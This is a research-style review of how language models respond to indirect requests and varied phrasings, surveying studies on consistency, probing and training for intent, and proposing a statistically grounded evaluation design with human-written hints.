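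Qin and colleagues found that training on instructions, larger size and worked examples in the prompt were all associated with lower scores. Models that use the whole network for every word also scored lower than models that send each word to a few specialised parts. All four factors mainly stabilised interactions between a few words, while interactions between many words stayed unstable. The main templates differed only in formatting, but a later check with real paraphrases gave the same pattern. The remaining instability could matter for hints, because a model has to combine a hint with several facts about the situation, whereas it can recognise a "Can you" request from those two words. Nobody has applied the measure to that comparison, though.

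*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares, across different wordings, the internal connections that matter most when two models rate text. Rephrasing the question and renaming labels, such as "Premise" to "Statement A", reduced the overlap between these connections by 10 to 25 points more than a lighter rewording did. In the worst case, two wordings of one task had about as little in common as two different tasks. That comparison used only the 50 strongest connections or components, so it exaggerates how much of the model's computation changed.

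### Whether a model represents the request itself

Researchers can test for a more specific kind of shared content with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one fact from a model's hidden states. If a probe could detect that Ann wants the window open, whichever sentence she used, the model would be representing the request separately from its wording.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) comes closest to this. It probes for what the sender of a message intended, rather than its wording, and reports that models represent this intent more reliably than they act on it. The intent corresponds to a direction among the hidden states, and shifting a state along it changes the model's behaviour. The simplest way to find such a direction is to subtract the average state without the intent from the average state with it. Here, that method mixed the intent with the model's own behaviour, so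 the researchers had to train a classifier on a later layer to separate the two.

If the same holds for indirect requests, a model that ignores a hint may still have recognised it. The email agents that sometimes left a task unfinished when the user asked indirectly might be an example. But the probing study doesn't compare several wordings of one request, and no published probe seems to.

A suitable experiment would train the probe to distinguish "Can you open the window?" as a request from the physiotherapist's use of the same words to ask about ability. Because the wording is identical, the probe couldn't succeed by detecting "Can you". The researchers would then test it, without further training, on "The air feels stuffy" said by someone who wants the window open and by someone who is only describing the room. If the probe distinguished these two cases, the model would be representing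 something that the familiar question and the hint have in common.

### What carries over from training

Early models trained to follow instructions did somewhat worse on instructions they had not seen in training. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) collected 319 new instructions from 36 graduate students for tasks in two large benchmarks. Five models had overall accuracy 2.2 to 5.6 points lower with the new instructions than with ones from their training data. Flan-T5-11B, for example, fell from 61.4% to 59.2%. On one group of classification tasks, however, two models lost 14 and 16 points.

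One result is better explained by stored patterns. On average across seven datasets, Flan-T5-11B did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. But the wrong-task instructions specified the right form of answer, and the model could often have guessed the task from the question and its options. The familiar wording may therefore have helped it produce a usable answer without identifying the task.

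The kind of training also affected how well models interpreted implied meaning. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested models on 600 exchanges in which the reply implies "yes" or "no". In one, Esther asks "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan says "I have to work". People were right 86% of the time. When given no examples, models with no training on instructions scored at most 61%, where guessing would give 50%. Models trained with one instruction per dataset did no better. But most models trained with a separate instruction for every example scored above 70%, and GPT-4 reached 82%.

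A wider variety of instructions may therefore teach models to look past the literal words, which would support generalised inference. Ruis and colleagues couldn't run a controlled comparison because the companies hadn't published how they trained their models. The closest they had was a Cohere model with and without this training. Without examples in the prompt, the trained version scored 60% and the untrained version 59%. With five examples, they scored 75% and 65% respectively. Examples with random answers helped the trained version about as much as correct ones, so the examples probably taught it the format of the task rather than how to interpret a reply. The training itself may also have partly taught the format. Replies like Juan's, which depend on the situation, were often harder for the models than replies that imply the same thing almost anywhere.

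### Training models to be consistent

In more recent studies, researchers train models directly for consistency. Choi trained three small models to restate a question, paraphrase it, and check that the same option was still correct before answering. The test used questions the models hadn't trained on. On general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B's consistency score on XParaCon rose from 2.186 to 2.629, meaning the average standard deviation between wordings fell by 26%. Its accuracy also rose, from 78.1% to 79.8%. On mathematics, its consistency score rose from 1.924 to 2.316, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%.

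The other two models improved less on general knowledge, with reductions of 12% for Mistral-7B and 5% for Qwen3-4B by the same calculation. Mistral also became slightly less consistent on mathematics. Choi chose the questions based on the Llama model's inconsistencies, so almost any change to that model would make it appear more consistent on them.

It's unclear how far the training carried over to new wordings. The test questions were new, but the same two commercial models wrote the paraphrases for training and testing, so the style of rewording was familiar. Only the trained models received a prompt telling them to paraphrase the question first. That prompt alone might have made the untrained models more consistent.

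The best evidence here that experience with some wordings helps with others comes from a harder test of transfer in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026). Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets, most of which had several human-written instructions each, then tested them on 11 datasets with unseen kinds of task and their own instructions. Training on several wordings usually gave higher accuracy than training on one. In the two smallest models, adding wordings also tended to make answers to the unseen tasks steadier, although each extra wording helped less than the one before. The models trained on more wordings also trained for more steps, but in early tests Sadrieh found no benefit from longer training alone.

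A penalty for inconsistency transferred less well to new tasks and wordings. Sadrieh tested a method that penalises a model during training when different wordings lead it to assign different probabilities to its answer. In the two Llama models, it brought those probabilities closer together than any other method did on familiar tasks and wordings, but the advantage disappeared on unseen ones. The test changed the tasks and the wordings together, so the unfamiliar tasks could be the cause.

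Another method trains the model to give paraphrases similar hidden states. Sadrieh applied it to the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. In two small models, it made the paraphrases' hidden states much more similar at that point, but the models' answers became no more consistent, and one model's score fell by 4.4 points. This counts against Liu and Chu's argument that distance between hidden states is the main cause of inconsistency. A related method from Sun and colleagues improved accuracy on new instructions, so similar hidden states may help in some settings, but Sadrieh's results show that they aren't enough by themselves.

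Sadrieh's own method changes how the model is trained. After each batch of examples, training slightly raises or lowers each of the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Different wordings of one example can push a parameter in opposite directions. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least two wordings did so for 57% of parameters, and averaging the adjustments cancelled about a fifth of their size. Sadrieh instead drops the smallest adjustments. Then, for each parameter, the method compares the total size of the upward and downward adjustments and averages only those in the direction with the larger total.

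The 57% rate of conflict is lower than chance. If five wordings, about the average in the study, each pushed every parameter up or down at random, at least two would push in opposite directions on 94% of parameters. So the different wordings changed the model in largely compatible ways. They conflicted most in the early layers and less in the later ones, and Sadrieh suggests that later layers depend less on the exact words.

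The method roughly halved the variation between wordings in the two small models, counting only examples that the model could solve with at least one wording. Accuracy fell somewhat in Llama-3.2-1B but not in Qwen3-0.6B. The advantage disappeared in the two models with 8 billion parameters, which Sadrieh trained by adjusting a small set of added parameters. Across all the methods, the gap between the best and worst wording was still 34% to 57% of average performance, depending on the model. Part of that gap comes from scoring the model's text against a reference answer. The gap shrank in every model when Sadrieh instead checked only which of the possible answers the model assigned the highest probability.

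Training a model to recognise paraphrases is a different goal from training it to respond to them consistently, because a model could be excellent at recognising them and still answer two duplicate questions differently. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, taught models to distinguish particular kinds of rewording, which made them better at spotting duplicate questions and plagiarism.

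### Training on familiar forms and testing on hints

None of these studies trains a model on conventional indirect requests and then tests it on hints for the same tasks. That experiment would directly test whether training on requests like "Can you...?" teaches a model anything beyond how to respond to that wording.

The test would need at least two copies of one model. One would train on tasks worded as "Can you forward this to Priya?", and the other on the same tasks worded as "Forward this to Priya", for the same number of steps. Both would then receive hints such as "Priya hasn't seen this yet". The second copy is necessary because any training on forwarding emails could help a model guess what the hint means. The first copy would have to do better than the second at interpreting the hints to show that the conventional wording had taught it something about them. The test would also need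 remarks that ask for nothing, in case the training had only made the model more likely to act on any remark.

| Change relative to the copy trained on direct requests | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Better on "Can you...?" but not on hints | Training strengthened a stored pattern |
| Better on both, and still leaves ordinary remarks alone | What the model learned carries over to unfamiliar wordings |
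| Better on both, but also acts on ordinary remarks | The model became readier to act on anything |

The email tasks that Chen and colleagues used would be a good starting point because they already have fixed outcomes. Researchers would have to write most of the conventional requests themselves, because few of the study's indirect rewrites can have been simple "Can you...?" questions. Such questions keep the original main verb, as in "Can you forward this?", and the rewrites seldom did.

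More practice might change nothing in a current chat assistant, which has already been trained on vast numbers of conventional requests. A model that has only learned to predict text would leave more room for improvement, although its training text will have included plenty of hints in novels and conversations. With the 90 tasks in WorkBench, an advantage of 10 points on hints, from 12 tasks gained and three lost, would give a p-value of about 0.04 on McNemar's test. Detecting a smaller effect would require more tasks.

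## Which phrasings an evaluation set should contain

An evaluator can't test every way of asking for a summary of an email, so they have to choose a sample of wordings. The best sample depends on what they want to find out.

### What the evaluation is for

To learn how an assistant performs in typical use, an evaluator should choose wordings in proportion to how often people use them. A rare hint then has little effect on the score.

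That sample would be a poor check on whether the assistant serves different people equally well. Suppose 90% of requests come from people who ask directly, and the assistant completes 95% of them. The other 10% come from people who hint, and it completes 60% of those. Its typical-use score is 91.5%, and an evaluator couldn't tell from that score that some users get much worse service. A random sample of 100 requests would also contain only about ten from people who hint, too few to measure the completion rate for that group well. To check for equal service, an evaluator has to include enough wordings from each group, however small, and report each group's results separately.

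Where possible, wordings meant to represent a group of users should come from that group. Chen and colleagues tested four varieties of English, including Nigerian and Indian English, using a program that rewrites standard American English by rule. They set the program to apply each variety's documented features as densely as possible, and they describe the result as a deliberate worst case. Their test therefore doesn't show how well an email assistant handles the way Nigerian users actually write.

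If failure would have serious consequences, the evaluator may instead want to know whether any reasonable wording makes the assistant fail, and should look for difficult wordings even if they are rare. The result depends heavily on how many wordings they try. If an assistant succeeds with each wording 95% of the time, independently, it will succeed with all four wordings in a set of four 81% of the time, but with all ten in a set of ten only 60% of the time. A score based on succeeding with every wording therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the number of wordings.

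*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends three scores: the share of questions a model gets right in every paraphrase, its average accuracy across paraphrases, and the share it gets right in at least one. The average measures typical performance if the sample reflects how people write, and the strictest score measures reliability. The most lenient score helps to show what a model knows, which is why Janeiro and colleagues gave each answer option its most favourable wording. It is less useful for indirect requests, because users choose their wording without knowing which one the model handles best.

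A developer who puts every user's text inside the same fixed instruction can pick the instruction that works best. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the highest score across instructions for that purpose and the average for announcing a new model. For products where users write their own prompts, they multiply the highest score by one minus the gap between the highest and the average. A model with a highest score of 90% and an average of 70% would get 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 72%.

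### How people word requests to ChatGPT

To weight wordings by frequency, an evaluator needs to know how people really ask. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, classified 2,000 English prompts from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Nearly all were directives, the linguists' term for attempts to get the hearer to do something, including answering a question. Indirect forms rose from 34.3% of directives in 2023 to 41.7% in 2025, and the mix of indirect forms changed as well:

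| Indirect form | Example | Share of indirect forms, 2023 | Share of indirect forms, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement | "I need this song translated." | 51.3% | 47.6% |
| Fragment | "translate song" | 12.5% | 21.7% |
| Raw input | Song lyrics, pasted without comment | 11.3% | 18.3% |
| Question | "Can you translate this song?" | 24.8% | 12.4% |

By 2025, the textbook form of indirect request, "Can you...?", was the least common of the four, with 51 of 410 examples. A test that used only this form would leave out the forms used in the other 359 examples (88%). An assistant that completed every "Can you...?" request but only 70% of requests in the other three forms would score 100% on that test and 74% on a sample with the 2025 mix.

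These questions are also rare among requests in general. 675 of the 2025 prompts asked ChatGPT to perform a task rather than only seeking information. About 39% of these were imperatives, 29% statements, and only 8% questions like "Can you...?"

The researchers define "indirect" broadly, as covering every directive that isn't an imperative, an information question or an explicit formula such as "I ask you to translate the song". By a narrower definition, "translate song" is a hurried imperative, and pasted lyrics have no sentence form. The statements presumably include hints as well as plain wants, such as "I need this song translated", so the figures don't show how common hints are.

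Many of the shorter forms also depend on earlier turns of the conversation. A user who has just received one translation can write "to English" and expect another, but that fragment can't be understood alone, so a test of typical use needs to include earlier turns. In 2025, 583 of the 1,000 prompts continued an existing conversation, compared with 538 in 2023. This increase doesn't fully explain why fewer task requests named the action, because the share also fell among opening prompts, from 67.6% to 55.4%.

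The sample has other limits. People may prefer to share conversations that went well or were funny. ChatGPT gained many new users between 2023 and 2025, so the trend doesn't necessarily mean that individuals changed how they ask. Šekrst and Karlić corrected labels that language models had first assigned, but didn't measure how often two people would choose the same label. Their preliminary sample from a Reddit community about prompting showed the opposite pattern. The percentages are a good guide to which forms an evaluation should include, but developers who want exact weights would do better to count the forms their own users write.

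### Why a few sentences can't represent the language

Herbert Clark gave the classic warning about samples of language in 1973, using a thought experiment that *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells. Two researchers want to know whether people respond differently to nouns and verbs. Each picks a few nouns and a few verbs at random and tests them on a group of people. Both find a significant difference, but in opposite directions.

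Both results may be true of the words that the researchers picked, but the researchers mistakenly generalize them to all nouns and verbs. Testing more people wouldn't correct this mistake, because everyone would see the same few words. Clark called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, since the researchers treat their words as fixed when they are a random sample. Forster and Dickinson simulated such mistakes in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation among people or among words, but not both, gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

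An evaluator makes the same mistake by running hundreds of tasks with the template "Can you...?" and reporting the result as the model's ability to handle indirect requests. The size of the error is easy to estimate. Suppose an evaluator uses the same m templates on n tasks, and each template helps or hurts about equally on every task. The variance of the average score is then roughly

variance ≈ (task variance)/n + (template variance)/m.

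Suppose an evaluation set has 500 tasks, with a task variance of 0.1 and a template variance of 0.0025, so a template's score typically differs from the average by about 5 points. With one template, the standard error, or typical error of the estimate, is √(0.1/500 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.052, or 5.2 points. With ten templates, it is √(0.1/500 + 0.0025/10) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points. Using 5,000 tasks with one template would only reduce the error to 5.0 points.

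An evaluator can use ten templates without running every task ten times. On the same assumptions, assigning each template to a different 50 of the 500 tasks would still give a standard error of about 2.1 points.

A comparison between direct and indirect wording is more sensitive to the choice of templates than a single score is, because the evaluator samples templates for both wordings. With one template for each, differences between templates alone give the gap in scores a standard error of √(2 × 0.0025) ≈ 0.071, or 7.1 points, however many tasks there are. A ten-point drop could plausibly come from the choice of templates. With ten templates for each, this part of the error falls to 2.2 points.

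*Can We Count on LLMs?* gives a reason not to rely on a single template, even one that seems obviously ordinary, because intuitions about which changes matter can be badly wrong, and a change that makes no difference to people may still affect a model. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes the remedy that psychologists and linguists have adopted, the mixed-effects model. It estimates the effect being studied, such as that of directness, while treating the particular sentences as a sample from many possible ones.

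### Testing many wordings cheaply

Running a large benchmark with 100 templates costs 100 times as much as running it with one. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, found a way to avoid most of that cost, which they call PromptEval. Imagine a grid with a row for each template and a column for each question. PromptEval runs only a small share of the cells, chosen so that every row and every column gets about the same number. It then estimates how helpful each template is (θ) and how hard each question is (β), and uses them to predict the empty cells:

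P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A template with θ = 1 would have a 73% chance of success on a question with β = 0 and a 27% chance on one with β = 2.

The completed grid gives an estimated score for every template. The median score describes typical performance, and Maia Polo's team suggest the 5% quantile (the score that only one template in 20 falls below) for users who know nothing about prompt engineering. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, PromptEval accurately estimated such figures for 100 templates with as much computation as running the test twice.

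The method suits conventional requests better than hints. "Can you...?" and "Would you mind...?" go with almost any task, so a few results are enough to estimate how well each works. "This email goes on forever" only makes sense for a few tasks, so it provides little data. The formula above also assumes that a template that helps on one question helps on all, but a hint may be obvious in one situation and obscure in another.

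Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) suggest in *ReliableEval* that evaluators choose the number of wordings by first testing a cheap model on a large set, such as 100. The evaluator then draws random subsets of different sizes and finds the smallest size at which the subsets' results reliably stay close to the full result. The evaluator uses that many wordings to test the more expensive models. The researchers suggest an error of at most one percentage point with 90% confidence.

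Reaching that precision can take many wordings. If scores typically vary by 5 points from one wording to another, a standard approximation gives (1.645 × 5 / 1)² ≈ 68 wordings. An evaluator who can accept an error of 3 points needs only about eight. Lior and colleagues found that the number depended on both the model and the benchmark, so an evaluator can't copy it from another study. However, the number for a small Llama model was a safe upper limit for a larger one.

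ReliableEval treats all wordings as equally likely. To estimate typical performance with it, an evaluator would have to sample common wordings more often than rare ones.

### Writing hints that people can understand

A hint for an evaluation has to be indirect, but clear enough that a failure is the model's fault. Mannekote, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Making Task-Oriented Dialogue Datasets More Natural by Synthetically Generating Indirect User Requests*, proposed three criteria:

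- **Appropriateness:** the remark fits the situation. Someone booking a bus wouldn't ask for a sandwich.
- **Unambiguity:** it points to only one of the available options. "I'm looking for tickets that give me additional benefits" fails if two kinds of ticket have extra benefits.
- **World-understanding:** this is how much the hearer has to know to make the connection. Asking for a restaurant with a Michelin star takes more knowledge than asking for a luxurious meal.

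GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 453 hints for a dataset called IndirectRequests. Crowdworkers ticked every option that each hint could imply, and a hint was ambiguous if it had more than one. To measure world-understanding, the workers estimated how likely an average six-year-old would be to connect the hint to what it implied. The researchers had first asked how "complex" this connection was, but found the word too subjective.

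GPT-4 could replace the crowdworkers for only part of this job. It agreed with them 84% of the time on what a remark implied, but its ratings of world-understanding correlated with theirs at only 0.34. An evaluator who used it to match sets of hints for difficulty could easily end up with one set that needs much more knowledge than another.

The hints in IndirectRequests specify a detail, such as the type of ticket, rather than an action, but the ticking method would work for actions too. Raters could read the situation and a list of actions the assistant might take, then tick every action that would satisfy the speaker. If "Summarise this email" and "This email goes on forever" get the same ticks, they pass the strict test for paraphrases in that situation.

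People can also write the hints. For *DIRECT*, Takayama, Kajiwara and Arase (2021) showed crowdworkers conversations between a customer and a booking service, and asked them to write a more direct and a more indirect version of the customer's message. The indirect version of "Something in the moderate price range would be good" was "I dont want to overspend but remember its also vacation." The 536 workers produced 71,498 pairs. Other workers judged that 95.0% of the indirect versions and 99.7% of the direct ones kept the original intention. The indirect versions also used a wider vocabulary, as we would expect if there are more ways to hint than to ask outright.

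### Twelve ways to be indirect

Language models tend to repeat themselves when they write hints. Chen and colleagues noticed that a model asked for one indirect rewrite per request kept reusing the same opening, so the evaluation tested responses to one phrase rather than to an indirect style. They therefore gave the model their list of 12 kinds of indirectness to work from. The examples below apply the list to the question "What time does Tuesday's budget meeting start?"

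| Kind of indirectness | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Hearer's knowledge | "Do you happen to know what time Tuesday's budget meeting starts?" |
| Desire | "I'd like to know what time Tuesday's budget meeting starts." |
| Reason | "I have to book a taxi that gets me to Tuesday's budget meeting on time." |
| Missing information | "I don't have a start time for Tuesday's budget meeting." |
| Uncertainty | "I can't work out from the email when Tuesday's budget meeting starts." |
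| Unclear detail | "The email says Tuesday's budget meeting is at 'the usual time', whatever that is." |
| Understatement | "I'm a bit hazy on the start time for Tuesday's budget meeting." |
| Presupposition | "The start time for Tuesday's budget meeting must be in that email somewhere." |
| Condition | "If you could tell me when Tuesday's budget meeting starts, I could plan my day." |
| Someone else's question | "Priya asked when Tuesday's budget meeting starts, and I couldn't tell her." |
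| Gap in the email | "The email doesn't seem to give a start time for Tuesday's budget meeting." |
| Apology | "Sorry if I missed it, but the start time for Tuesday's budget meeting..." |

For each request, the model wrote six candidate phrasings in one call, each of a different kind. Among those that passed simple automatic checks, the program kept the one whose opening words it had used least so far. This method covers many forms well, but it makes rare openings more common than they are in real messages, so the results don't estimate typical use.

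The list probably also has few mild hints, because the instructions required every rewrite to show exactly which detail the user wanted, so even the hints name most of what the user is asking about. Another weakness is that "The email doesn't seem to give a start time" is false if the email does give one. A model that goes along with this claim has made a mistake, but not necessarily because the request was indirect.

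### What the checks remove

Each rewrite then had to pass several checks. A program rejected it if a number from the original was missing. A language model judged whether it asked for exactly the same thing, whether it was indirect, and whether a person might have written it. All 400 indirect rewrites of the EnronQA questions passed, compared with 64 of the 90 rewrites of WorkBench tasks, so it seems easier to hint at a question than at an office task.

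Dropping the tasks whose rewrites failed can bias the results. Suppose an assistant succeeds on 80% of the 64 tasks that have an acceptable hint, but would succeed on only half of the other 26 if someone wrote good hints for them. Its success rate over all 90 tasks would be 71%. The assistant could also do better on the other 26 than on the 64, and nobody can tell which is true without writing the missing hints. At the least, an evaluator should compare direct and indirect wording on the same 64 tasks and report how many others were dropped. Most of the failed rewrites had lost the detail that identifies a record, so a better solution is to put such details in the situation. If the user has just opened Priya's email of 3 March, a hint doesn't need to mention Priya or the date.

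A model that judges whether a hint asks for the same thing as the original can introduce a subtler bias by rejecting hints it doesn't understand. If it does, the evaluation will contain mainly hints that models find easy, and the tested models will look better than they are. Older automatic methods were especially prone to this. When Takayama, Kajiwara and Arase ran two paraphrase detectors on their human-written pairs, one recognised 64.9% as paraphrases and the other only 35.3%.

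Chen's team checked their judge's questions by hand. Two members labelled the same 120 rewrites and always agreed on whether the request was unchanged, but only 20 of those rewrites were indirect. Having people read a sample of the rejected hints would show whether the judge had discarded good ones.

Using a model to write the phrasings causes problems too. When Mizrahi and colleagues checked paraphrases written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10% of those for one benchmark and 16% for another were incorrect. Current models are surely more accurate, but a model may also do unusually well on requests written in its own style. In the email study, gpt-5.4-mini wrote the rewrites and was also one of the three models tested, so its measured losses from indirect wording may be slightly too small.

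Janeiro and colleagues checked whether their results depended on which model wrote the paraphrases. They used Claude for their main experiment, then repeated it with GPT and Gemini and saw the same trend. They also cite research showing that model judges tend to favour their own outputs. Because judges are also sensitive to the wording of their instructions, *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) rewords the judging prompt several times and combines the results. An evaluator could do the same and have people review the cases where the verdicts conflict.

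### A design for 100 tasks

These methods can be combined into an evaluation of moderate size. It would start with 100 tasks whose outcomes a program or a person can check, each set in a situation that makes the request clear. Every task would have three wordings at each of five levels. For a long email that the user has just opened, one of the three might be:

| Level | Example | The same words when no summary is wanted |
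| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | "Summarise this email." | None |
| Conventional question | "Can you summarise this email?" | The user is listing the assistant's features and has asked for yes or no answers only |
| Conventional statement | "I'd like a summary of this email." | None |
| Strong hint | "This email goes on forever." | The user already has a summary and is explaining why they needed it |
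| Mild hint | "I've only got two minutes before my meeting." | The user is telling the assistant when to stop a timer |

Statements of want have their own level because Searle and the 1989 scale classify them differently, and because statements were so common in the ChatGPT sample. To measure typical use, the evaluator should also include fragments and pasted text, with the earlier conversation needed to understand them.

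The last column tests whether assistants act on familiar words regardless of the situation. One wording from each of the three levels would have a matched situation of this kind, and these situations should vary to keep models from relying on a shortcut.

The set then has 1,500 requests and 300 matched cases in which the assistant shouldn't do the task. Ten people would read each one and tick every response that would satisfy the speaker, including "do nothing" and "ask first". A wording would enter the main set if at least eight of the ten accepted the intended response and the ticks broadly matched those for the direct wording. The evaluator would keep the other wordings in a separate set to test whether models are unsure about the same requests as people. The DIRECT researchers paid 6 cents for each quality judgement in 2021. At that rate, the 18,000 judgements would cost $1,080. Fair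 pay would be higher now, but still manageable.

At least one of the three wordings at each level should come from a person, and no model under test should write or judge any of them. The evaluator should also withhold one wording per level until the final test, so that developers can't tune their assistants to it. Some of the withheld hints should be of a kind that appears nowhere else in the set, such as reporting a colleague's question. Otherwise, an assistant trained on the published kinds of hint could pass without being any better at understanding new ones.

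Each wording needs several runs to separate random variation from the effect of the prompt, as *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) also argues. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) recommends 4, 8 or 16 runs per item. Four would be enough for this design, because extra wordings are worth more than extra runs. Suppose the gap between two levels has a variance of 0.04 across tasks, and that wordings of one task at one level, and repeat runs of one wording, each have a variance of 0.06. With w wordings per level and r runs of each, the standard error of the average gap is

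√{[0.04 + 2 × (0.06/w + 0.06/(wr))] / 100}.

Running one wording once gives a standard error of 5.3 points. Running that wording 12 times reduces the standard error to 4.1, but splitting the 12 runs evenly among three wordings reduces it to 3.0. The evaluation could then detect a ten-point drop fairly reliably, but probably not a three-point one. This design would take 7,200 runs per model.

The formula assumes that each task has its own wordings. If all 100 conventional questions began with "Can you", the evaluator would be testing only one template, so each level should use at least ten forms, spread across the tasks.

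*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends analyzing results with paired comparisons between conditions that use the same items. A mixed-effects model can make these comparisons while accounting for variation between tasks and between wordings.

For each level, the evaluator should report the average success rate, the share of tasks completed with every wording, and how often the outcome changed between wordings. The changes among direct wordings give a baseline for the other levels. The evaluator should also report the share of matched cases in which the assistant did the task when nobody wanted it, and the number of tasks for which nobody could write an acceptable hint. Clarifying questions should be counted separately, since asking first may be the best response to a mild hint but is rarely a good response to "Summarise this email."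 A developer can then weight the levels by how its own users write, and someone checking for equal service can look at the level where the assistant does worst.
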